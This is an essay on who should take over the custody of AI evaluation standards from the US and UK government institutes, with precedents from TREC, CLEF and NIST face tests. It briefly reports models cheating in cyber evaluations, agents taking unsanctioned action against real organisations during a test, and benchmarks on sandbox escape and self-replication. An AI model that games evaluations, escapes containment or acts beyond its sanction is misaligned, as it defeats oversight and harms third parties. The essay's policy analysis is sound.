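# Who should look after AI evaluation standards once governments stop running them

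## What governments have built and how to judge a handoff

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The companies that build advanced systems run these tests on their own products, and since late 2023 a few governments have run them too, through institutes with their own technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are the best known. They have produced tests, free testing software and practical knowledge about how to measure a system without getting misleading results.

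Each test needs a custodian, a body that corrects it when it breaks, revises it when AI systems become too capable for it, and withdraws it when it stops measuring anything. For now, the custodian is mostly the government that paid for the work. A handoff transfers some or all of the custodian's duties from government to an outside body. Incubation is the period before a handoff, when a government body creates, funds and runs the test. Anyone planning a handoff for AI can draw on earlier cases, including the internet's names and numbers, smart grid standards, records of software vulnerabilities, car crash tests and the certification of health software.

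### One test and four terms

A test of cyber-attack skill is one example of an evaluation. Engineers build a cyber range, which is a simulated company network, run an AI agent in it with some tools, and record how far it gets. In early 2026 AISI tested seven language models on two ranges it had built, to see how well they could sustain a long sequence of attack steps.

A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The range becomes a benchmark if evaluators keep the network and its weaknesses fixed, award a point for each step, and run every new model through the same test.

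The evaluation protocol is the written procedure for running the test. It specifies what access the tester gets, which tools the agent may use, how much time or computing it may spend, and how to score and report the result. These choices can change the result. Testers usually cap the computing an agent may use, and AISI showed in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and how fast the field appears to be moving. Two honest testers using the same range but different caps will report different results for the same model. AISI also found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a protocol has to specify who reads the logs and how to treat a score obtained by cheating.

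An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how evaluations must be done or what result counts as acceptable. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model completes 20 of the 30 steps in a range. Whether 20 is too many for a public release is a judgement about risk that measurement can't settle. Arguments over who should be custodian are mostly about this last kind of decision, though the other three take up most of the staff time.

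### Two institutes without powers of compulsion

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024. It has since added tools for reading transcripts of agents' work, for statistical analysis of results, and for stopping a test once its estimate has settled. Its benchmarks include RepliBench, which tests whether a system could copy itself autonomously, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed software compartment it runs in. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations.

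CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, responsible for voluntary testing, joint research and best practices for commercial systems. In May 2026 it signed agreements with those three companies to test models before release, adding to its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

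Both bodies were called the "AI Safety Institute" until their governments renamed them in 2025. Britain replaced "safety" with "security", and the United States replaced it with "standards" and "innovation". The two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, and they continued to work together after the renaming, testing the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Even so, the renaming is a reminder that a custodian inside government takes its priorities from whoever governs.

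Neither institute can make a company submit a model. AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and CAISI likewise depends on signed agreements. Anyone can download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one once it is on sale, but the agreements give testers time with a model before its release. A successor would therefore inherit no legal power over the tested companies, only relationships that might not transfer.

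AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environment and says work remains. Whoever takes over tests of this kind would also take on this hazard, so they need a secure facility and people who know how to run one.

### The American position in December 2026

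On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sixty days to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber skill and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model crosses the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help to choose those partners. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role.

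The section ends by stating that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that, in practice, the government has no veto and the 30 days are the maximum period of access, with no mandatory wait.

The US government now has a benchmark for the kind of test in the running example and a threshold that serves as a standard, and both are secret. Officials announced in August that they had met the deadline for the framework, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents. The companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public still did not know the thresholds, the models they covered or the list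 of trusted partners.

The second development went the other way, towards industry. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company undertakes to:

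- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- empower an internal team to check that those controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism and that Congress was still at an impasse over legislation.

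Dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. (The December statement lists SpaceX where the September reports have xAI.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
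| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (a stated aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, no date binds the auditors to finish anything.

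Everything published so far indicates that the signatories will write the minimum standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that "the signatories committed to having in place minimum internal standards", which names no agency or standards body as drafter. It is less clear whether the signatories will write one shared text or six separate ones. "Internal" suggests six, while the September promise to meet and write standards together suggests one.

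These will shape the audits, though they will not be evaluation standards in the strict sense, because they concern how a company monitors its own models and need not specify how anyone tests them. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A firm with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord leaves open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor might end up reviewing controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the accord does leave these questions open.

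No government has announced a general handoff of AI evaluations. AISI is still adding to its tests, and in October it set out plans to work with industry to develop technical best practice for AI developers. The US task force has only begun its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October with 120 days to run, which takes it to about mid-February 2027, and commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover model control and accountability. The long-term custodian has therefore yet to be chosen.

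Some of this work has shifted outside government without any such announcement, though, and a government can lose control of evaluation standards gradually without ever deciding to give it up. CAISI's brief included best practices for commercial AI, but under the accord the companies write their own. Outside contributors help maintain Inspect Evals, AISI's open collection of tests. There is also a proposal for an industry-funded regulator under government supervision.

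### Three yardsticks

A body has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions accept its right to make them. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people may accept a decision: they had a part in making it, or it solves their problem. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added the procedure between participation and results, meaning whether the people deciding do so openly, accountably and competently. In her account, good results can partly make up for limited participation, and strong participation can partly make up for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for weakness in either, but bad procedure can discredit both.

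A custodian can then be judged by who took part, whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made, and whether the product worked as intended. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write such standards, offers more concrete checks. Its signatories want these bodies to publish their funding, define membership categories tightly enough that companies subject to the standard cannot join as another kind of member, keep industry from choosing the non-industry members, and show how each comment was handled. The signatories had climate policy in mind, but the checks are easy to apply to AI evaluation standards.

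The June framework does badly here. Only agencies and developers took part, the procedure is closed, and the public cannot judge the quality of the results because they are classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects in particular that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes keeping the tests classified but adding third-party assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. This would improve the procedure but would not widen participation much.

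Responsiveness is how quickly and how well a custodian corrects, updates or retires a standard when needs change. Speed can be measured from the day the custodian or the public learned of a fault to the day the custodian replaced the standard with a corrected version or withdrew it. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the length doubles every four months, models will be able to handle tasks 64 times as long by the end of a two-year revision, but only about a fifth longer by the end of a one-month revision. A custodian can also be quick because it consults nobody, or because it quietly relaxes a threshold the week a company complains, so each case also needs a note of what changed and who wanted it.

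Capture is the test that people apply most loosely. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers away from the public interest and towards its own. A charge of capture needs an account of the public interest that others can contest, evidence that policy shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and did something capable of causing it. Industry participation is not enough to show capture, and neither is an outcome that industry likes. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still help but less than they should. Most of the realistic worries about a custodian of AI evaluation standards concern weak capture.

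By this test the accord is not evidence of capture, at least not yet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, so on the public record the government chose self-regulation. The minimum standards have not been written yet, so nobody can show that they have drifted. The test is harder to apply when a custodian works in secret, because proof of intent comes from minutes, emails and drafts, and outsiders can read few of them. A lack of evidence that such a custodian has been captured is therefore little reassurance.

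These precedents are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. They are the transfers that left a paper trail, and one that failed quietly in its second year probably left less of one. They can still show how a particular arrangement produced a particular result, which is useful if the same mechanism could operate in AI. One reason it might not is pace, since AI changes every few months while the physics of car crashes stays the same. Another is the need for secrecy. Domain names and vulnerability records are useful because everyone can read them, but a cyber range tests little more than memory once its solution is in a model's training data.

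## Deciding which parts to hand over and which to keep in government

A government that wants to stop running AI evaluations can give up some parts of the work and keep others. A cyber range, for example, comes with software that launches the agent and records what it does, a network with hidden weaknesses, written instructions for testers, a score above which officials start to worry, and a name. Different bodies can hold these parts. The table lists eight parts that a planner could transfer separately, with the main loss from handing each one over and the main loss from keeping it.

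| Part | What is lost if it leaves government | What is lost if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | The staff who know its faults, unless they move too | Protection against one agency's budget cuts |
| Public test items | Very little, since anyone can copy them | Staff time that could go to tests only government can run |
| Held-out test items | Secrecy, as more people and organisations hold them | Outside checks on whether the questions are any good |
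| Written protocols | A neutral hand on choices such as the computing cap | Speed, and the knowledge of people who run agents every day |
| Thresholds for "safe enough" | Public accountability for a judgement about risk | Stability, because a new administration can move them |
| Running of tests | Cleared staff, secure facilities and existing agreements with companies | Replication by independent teams |
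| Classified findings | Legal protection and the intelligence that explains them | The public's ability to judge the results |
| Name and copyright | A lever over a custodian that misuses the test | The custodian's freedom to revise and license it |

US law gives no domestic copyright in most works by federal employees, so CAISI has little copyright to transfer and its names matter more.

Some of these parts are hard to separate. Suppose a government keeps its threshold for the range at 20 of 30 steps and hands the protocol to an outside custodian. If the custodian lowers the computing cap, models complete fewer steps, and a system that would have met the threshold may now fall short even though the threshold hasn't changed. The government would need to tie its threshold to a dated version of the protocol and decide for itself when to adopt a newer one.

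Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a test result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. A successor that receives a test without the design records and failed versions may produce scores it can't interpret.

### Separate money for separate functions

The industry-funded regulator now under discussion in Washington would take over several of these parts. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States.

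Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that model as a reasonable start but want to split the work into three functions with separate finances. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know the agencies involved. Their division is:

- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only non-industry money would pay for these.
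- Shared infrastructure, meaning the testing instruments that every evaluator uses. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation of actual models, by institutions with a record of public-interest work. Their example pairs RAND, a research institute with decades of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit.

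The argument rests on a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict with a board on which public governors outnumber industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own, so they separate the funding as well.

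Keeping company money away from the definition of a pass seems right. But the line between specifications and infrastructure is less clear than the proposal implies. Testing software has default settings for how many attempts an agent gets, which tools it has and when the run stops, and these affect scores just as the computing cap does. An engineering body that depends on company money could therefore shift every score without editing a specification. Planners could avoid this by treating any setting that changes a score as part of the specification. Industry would still pay for the computing, storage and logging, which are probably most of the cost.

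Nguyen and colleagues never say clearly who pays for the evaluations. They want companies to make multiyear financial commitments in the same agreement that grants access to their models, including internal ones, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either the money or the access. If some of that money goes to the evaluators, a company couldn't cut their funding mid-term to punish a harsh report, but the evaluators would still worry about renewal. That would recreate the credit-rating problem in the same function where it did damage, because the agencies sold the ratings themselves.

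Separate budgets don't guarantee separate staff either. Under the proposal, companies lend engineers to build the shared instruments, and whoever writes the specifications will need those engineers' advice. Nguyen and colleagues would address this with stable careers for evaluators and conflict-of-interest rules, which are sensible but will take years.

Under Nguyen and colleagues' plan, government would keep a narrow role. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence about threats to improve the tests but would not write them. Findings would be divided into three levels: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because they expect secrecy to spread wherever nobody has limited it. The June framework gives government a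 much larger role, including writing the standard.

### The Oxford criteria

In a memo associated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues sort individual tests rather than functions. The memo addresses who should develop new tests, and they wrote it when the government institutes still had "safety" in their names. It is still useful for a handoff, because a custodian who revises a test is developing it again.

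They compare four ways to build a test. A government institute can build it alone, which gives good security and independence but costs a lot and does nothing to develop the field outside government. It can hire experts to build the test jointly, which adds specialist skill but requires some coordination. An institute, a foundation or a company can fund a third party to work independently, which encourages experiment and replication but leaves government less able to check quality. Or the AI company can build the test itself, which is cheap and draws on its expertise, but the company has an obvious interest in a favourable result.

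The choice among them depends on eight criteria. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject expertise is;
- whether developers need classified information;
- how urgent the test is;
- how much it matters that the developer has an incentive to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires;
- what it costs;
- which technical skills it needs;
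- how easily somebody else can verify that it works.

The sorting has two steps. A planner first asks who is able to develop the test, which rules out anyone without the necessary clearance, access, skill or money. The planner then asks which of the remaining candidates would produce an effective test fastest and which are independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the planner also asks whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how long that would take. Verification can make up for some lack of independence, so a company may reasonably write a test that outsiders can check in an afternoon.

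Letting companies write some of the tests only works if someone in government can still check them. Moving the technical staff out of government along with the tests weakens the case for letting companies write any. Even a government that hands over nearly everything else should probably keep a few people who can rebuild a test and find its faults.

The memo's examples also show how quickly decisions about who should run a test can become outdated. For tests of cyber misuse that need no access to a model's inner workings, Thurnherr and colleagues rated the sensitivity of the information as medium. They recommended funding several third parties and possibly requiring companies to build verifiable tests too. Since then, the US government has decided to classify its cyber benchmarks, and AISI's agents have acted against real organisations during a test. Both developments strengthen the case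 for keeping these tests in government, at least for the most capable models. Thurnherr and colleagues do tell public bodies to keep monitoring the criteria, and a handoff agreement could set a date for doing so.

### What NIST kept and what moved to Europe

NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search technology, since 1992 with sponsorship from the Defense Department. NIST supplies documents and questions, participants run their own systems and return ranked lists, and NIST judges the answers. TREC has a programme committee from government, industry and academia, and it makes its test collections and scoring software available to researchers.

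The programme has lasted because its contents keep changing. Each of its "tracks" is devoted to one kind of search problem, and Soboroff and Awad (2026) describe the tracks in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* as incubators for new research areas. They report 22 participating groups in 1992, 121 in 2011, 46 in 2023 and 73 in 2025.

TREC's funding is uncertain even though it has stayed at NIST. In its call for 2027 proposals, TREC (2026) warns that NIST can't predict its resources so far ahead. Every track must reapply with a concrete plan for writing questions and judging answers that doesn't rely on NIST. NIST still hopes to support as much human judging as it can. If it can't support that work, it will keep the name and the calendar while volunteers do the most laborious part. In AI evaluation, the companies being tested have the most staff to volunteer, so handing over work because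 resources are short could do real harm.

The European-language work left NIST in a more orderly way. NIST added a track for searching across languages in 1997 and soon found that one site could not easily write good questions in several languages. From 1998, groups in Switzerland, Germany and Italy shared the question writing with NIST. Participation remained lopsided, though. In *Cross-Language Information System Evaluation*, Peters counted six North American groups among the nine that took part that year.

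At the end of 1999 the organisers decided to coordinate work on European languages from Europe, and the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) began in 2000. Braschler and Peters describe in *Cross-Language Evaluation Forum* how TREC turned to Chinese and then Arabic, and how the two programmes coordinated their schedules. NIST was later a member of the CLEF consortium, and the European Commission paid for the early campaigns.

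CLEF's new custodians had therefore already done part of the job for about two years, and the old one stayed on as a partner. Public funding also continued well after the move. Ferro and Rosso (2013) reported in *CLEF 2013* that an EU project was still covering part of the cost of the annual events when the organisers decided to set up a legal entity. That entity, a non-profit association, now runs on contributions from its community. The 2025 meeting drew a record 254 participants, according to Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum*. CLEF took thirteen years just to form the association, so two years is probably too short for a spun-out AI test to become self-supporting.

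TREC and CLEF are weaker evidence about capture. Braschler and Peters present CLEF more as a forum for trying out ideas than as a competition, and TREC forbids participants from using their results in advertising. No regulator blocks a product because of a bad score in either programme, so companies have had little reason to influence the programmes in their favour.

Face recognition is closer to AI safety testing in this respect, because vendors do publicise their rankings. NIST has kept control of both the test data and the running of the tests. Under the procedure in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a developer fits its software to a published interface, encrypts it and sends it to NIST, which runs it on images the developer never sees. Entry is free and open to companies worldwide. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits developers to one submission every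 four months in most of the main tracks, which restricts how much they can learn from repeated attempts.

This arrangement lets NIST study questions that vendors might prefer to avoid. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images for a 2019 report on how accuracy varies between demographic groups. The current tests use mugshots, visa photographs and border images, which a private custodian would have trouble obtaining.

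Relying on one custodian leaves testing open to interruption. In summer 2025 NIST closed the face tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported. The closure was short, and by March 2026 new developers were again appearing in the results.

A European group could take over part of TREC because participants run their own systems on their own copies of the documents. Any group that took over the face tests would also need to receive the images. A group that took over AI evaluations with held-out items would likewise need the secret questions, and it would face the further difficulty of having to send them to the developer's servers, where an advanced model usually runs.

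### Whether government is a safe place to keep a test

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the federal government will support AI evaluation consistently. Much of its evaluation work rests on executive orders and budget-office guidance, which each administration can reinterpret or rescind. Layoffs at NIST threatened CAISI's staffing, and when CAISI was renamed in 2025, its focus shifted towards competitiveness and national security.

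NIST may have stopped running ARIA, a programme that tested AI applications with people using them in realistic settings. Its pilot covered seven applications. By the time the report appeared, two of its eight authors had left NIST, and Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that the planned next rounds were going ahead. CAISI still does a different kind of testing, on American companies' models before release.

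The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small federal unit, completed more than 120 evaluations across agencies from 2015, but it no longer exists. An independent commission would have more protection than an office inside a department, but only while presidents can't dismiss its members at will or direct its decisions.

One argument for keeping evaluation work in government is that no outside body can match government on secrecy or on access to models. The secrecy argument is strong, but only for a small set of tests. Thurnherr and colleagues note that private developers can't work with the most sensitive material at all in some areas of national security, and that large-scale development with classified data is difficult for them even where it is legal. They also warn against exaggerating this, since much biological testing needs no clearance. Any body with early access to every leading model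 would also become a prime target for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, and a new nonprofit would struggle to defend itself.

Access to models is a fairly weak reason to keep evaluation in government, because the institutes have no legal right of access for a successor to lose. Government can create such a right, but Thurnherr and colleagues suggest it could also use that power for others, by requiring companies to open their models to a named outside tester or by negotiating the terms of access for that tester.

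These arguments mostly concern different parts of the programme. Political risk is a reason to move software, public items and protocols out of government, since they work just as well elsewhere, but classified items and findings have reason to stay because they are secret. The choice of agency matters for whatever stays. Ho and colleagues think the Energy Department's AI testbeds have had more continuity than CAISI's programmes because they sit inside the national laboratories, which a Commerce Department reorganisation would not affect.

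### Sorting three assets

Suppose an institute has to find homes for a public coding benchmark, a biological-weapons test and a protocol for testing agents.

The government should hand over the whole coding benchmark, both items and software. The benchmark is a set of software bugs, each with automatic checks for whether a model has fixed it. Developing it requires no classified information or special access, many universities and nonprofits have the skill, and anyone can rerun the checks and expose a bad item. Companies advertise their scores, so none of them should own it. If officials started to treat a certain score as a sign of danger, they would need a second, secret set of bugs under their own control.

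The biological-weapons test has to be split in two before anyone can decide what to hand over. One half measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, and this testing requires classified knowledge of pathogens and deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government build this half in-house, and the case for also keeping the test items, the testing and the findings in government is about as strong as such a case can be.

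The other half is a human-uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with tasks that matter for misuse, using only public information. They recommend funding several outside groups to do this, and perhaps also requiring companies to develop verifiable tests. The study's inputs are harmless enough, but its result might not be, since an attacker would like to know if novices got much further with one particular model. The outside groups therefore need an agreed route for reporting such a finding to government before they recruit participants.

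Very little of the agent protocol needs to be secret, and engineers at the tested companies know the most about how agents behave. But the companies also benefit from a low computing cap, so they should supply drafts and evidence to an outside custodian that doesn't depend on their money. Nguyen and colleagues would place any specification with such a custodian. Government testers can keep using the same text. TREC and CLEF used a common scoring method on two continents, and the method remained in use after they split.

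Governments should keep the protocol's rules for containing an agent during a test, at least at first, because a custodian without a secure facility has no good way to find out whether the rules work.

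## Choosing a type of custodian

Once a government has decided to part with something like the agent-testing protocol, it has to find a body to receive it. Six types are plausible:

- Consensus standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE write standards through open committees.
- Industry consortia are groups of companies that share a technical job. The two relevant ones differ a lot. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, describe MLCommons as a multistakeholder group that builds benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum as a small alliance of leading AI developers that works out best practices.
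- Independent nonprofits and universities already test some models.
- A clearinghouse, so far only a proposal, would be a federal office that accredits auditors and assigns them to companies.
- An international network already links ten government institutes and offices.
- A supervised self-regulatory organisation would follow the FINRA pattern.

| Type of custodian | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Independence from tested companies | Acceptance abroad | Cost |
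|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standards body | Broad, but thin on testing advanced models | Slow | Poor | Medium | High | Little for government, a lot for small participants |
| MLCommons | High in engineering | Fast | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Members pay |
| Frontier Model Forum | Highest | Fast | High for company secrets | None | Low | Members pay |
| Independent nonprofit or university | High, in a few subjects | Fast | Medium | High, if its money is independent too | Medium | Moderate, with no secure source |
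| Government-overseen clearinghouse | Mostly the auditors' own | Medium | High | High | Low | A new public office plus audit fees |
| International network of institutes | High | Medium | High at home, low between members | High | High among members | Small, while members keep their institutes |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | High | Medium | High | Low to medium | Low | Industry pays |

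These ratings are judgements about each type of custodian, and a well-run body could do better than its type suggests. "Acceptance abroad" means how likely foreign governments and companies are to use the custodian's work. The ratings for speed and independence are the easiest to dispute.

### The case for private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue at length for the first row. They accept that private standards may not be ideal, but think critics should compare them with actual governments rather than a perfect regulator. Governments struggle to hire because private pay for a new AI PhD can reach $800,000. Officials also hear about developments late. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that each system would serve a particular use, and lawmakers had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. The people who build these systems are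 less likely to be surprised by such changes, and a standards committee can include them alongside academics and civil society.

They also expect competition between standards to improve them. Many people once thought Bluetooth would become the main wireless link to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed, and no official had to pick it.

I don't think that last argument transfers well to evaluations.

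Someone who picks a poor wireless standard has to live with the poor connection, but when a company picks an easy safety test, it gets a good score and other people bear most of the risk. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies' preferences can differ from the public's. To counter this, they rely on bad publicity, liability under existing law, and the threat of government regulation if voluntary standards are weak.

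A handoff weakens that threat, because a government without its own testers will find it harder to tell when voluntary standards have failed. Companies would still face liability, but a lax standard could help them in court, since they can cite compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care.

The "medium" rating for independence is also open to challenge. Mueller and Yoo think fears of corporate dominance are somewhat exaggerated, since chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders want different things. That is plausible for a committee that also includes hospitals and banks, because buyers want to know if a product is dangerous. It does not apply to the Frontier Model Forum, where every member is a developer. Large firms also employ full-time standards specialists who can answer every proposal, while a charity may struggle to send one person.

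ISO and its sister body, the IEC, have issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, but most concern management, governance and terminology. A committee that took over the agent protocol would have to recruit people who run agents. ISO and the IEC do have reach, with national bodies from 165 countries.

Mueller and Yoo themselves criticize ISO. An independent expert has to go through a national standards body, which sets its own entry rules, and civil-society groups with "liaison" status have limited voting rights. ISO's main AI management standard cost 199 Swiss francs, about $250, in mid-2025. Researchers shouldn't have to buy a test protocol to check it, so it would be reasonable to ask ISO to publish test protocols for free.

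### Open committees and small expert bodies

Open committees are slow because of how they define consensus. ISO and the IEC require that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue and that the committee tries to reconcile conflicting arguments, though they don't require unanimity. Each new participant can raise objections that the others must answer. Organisers can save time by taking majority votes or shortening comment periods, but this mostly hurts minorities and groups without full-time staff. Mueller and Yoo think that once a committee passes a certain size, extra participants add gridlock and very little legitimacy.

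*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes the small consortia of private firms that emerged around the 1980s. They worked faster than larger standards bodies because they bypassed wide deliberation and served a narrower set of interests. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of the slow pace at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, and left to form the World Wide Web Consortium.

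Openness can't be the only reason standards work is slow. The IETF has no formal membership and lets anyone take part, yet its networking protocols beat ISO's in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO planned its design in advance, with the backing of many governments, and the design came out more complex than anyone needed. IETF engineers wanted to see working software before they approved a standard. Some of the delay comes from arguing on paper about things that a trial could settle.

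Evaluators could copy the IETF's order of work. Suppose they disagree about the computing cap for the cyber range. A small expert group can run the same models at several caps and publish how the scores change, probably within weeks. The group has no special right to decide how much risk the public should accept, so the open committee would decide that after seeing the results. The committee would still need time, but much less than if every delegation also had to debate the experiment.

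An open committee can also be less representative than it looks. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil-society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The committee could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to answer the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each class of participant, which would prevent this but slow the committee down.

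In *GPAI Evaluation Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a small body with public authority by proposing a dedicated group inside the institutions that the EU AI Act created. The group would uphold qualities in evaluations such as internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

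Those three qualities have since entered EU practice by another route. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the international network of institutes, NAAIMES, notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate all three. The European committees CEN and CENELEC took on the work on formal standards for the AI Act. Somebody must still judge whether a particular test has the required qualities, and keep judging as models change. The taskforce's proponents intended it to do that job.

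### What the comparison with standards hides

Abdu and Jacobs, who study information and technology at the University of Michigan, raise a problem that comes before the choice of custodian. Officials and companies talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the evaluations unearned authority. In other fields, experts first agree on what a product must do, then test whether it does. In AI, the tests came first and have taken the place of that agreement.

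A developer can publish a benchmark with "safety" in its name, and people then take a good score as proof of safety, although nobody outside the company helped decide what safety means. Writing the test also makes the developer look like an authority on safety. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement on which to use, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

Abdu and Jacobs give the renaming of CAISI as an example, since officials put "standards" in its name and evaluations at the centre of its work. They also discuss Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI testing with the testing of aircraft and cars and called for more money for measurement because AI testing was so immature. They read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry's experts at the centre. It may well have had that effect,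 but Amodei was right that the measurement was immature.

Their argument matters for a handoff because a custodian's name can have the same effect. If ISO took over a public coding benchmark, buyers would probably trust the scores more, even if none of the test items had changed.

Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want experts on the relevant harm, people affected by AI systems, and representatives of the public interest to take part. If followed strictly, that order has the same weakness as ISO's network design. Nobody could have written sensible rules for containing an agent before anyone had run agents and watched them escape. However, a planner can settle early what the test is for and who will decide what counts as a pass, and should put both in writing before the test gets an official name.

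The criticism applies most strongly to benchmarks that developers promote themselves. AISI's staff had no model to sell when they built the cyber ranges, but the public also had no say in what those ranges should measure, and moving them to a respected nonprofit wouldn't change that.

### Who chooses the auditor

AI companies currently choose their own outside auditors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would instead assign an auditor to each audit. It would also oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, and fund the system through opt-in industry fees.

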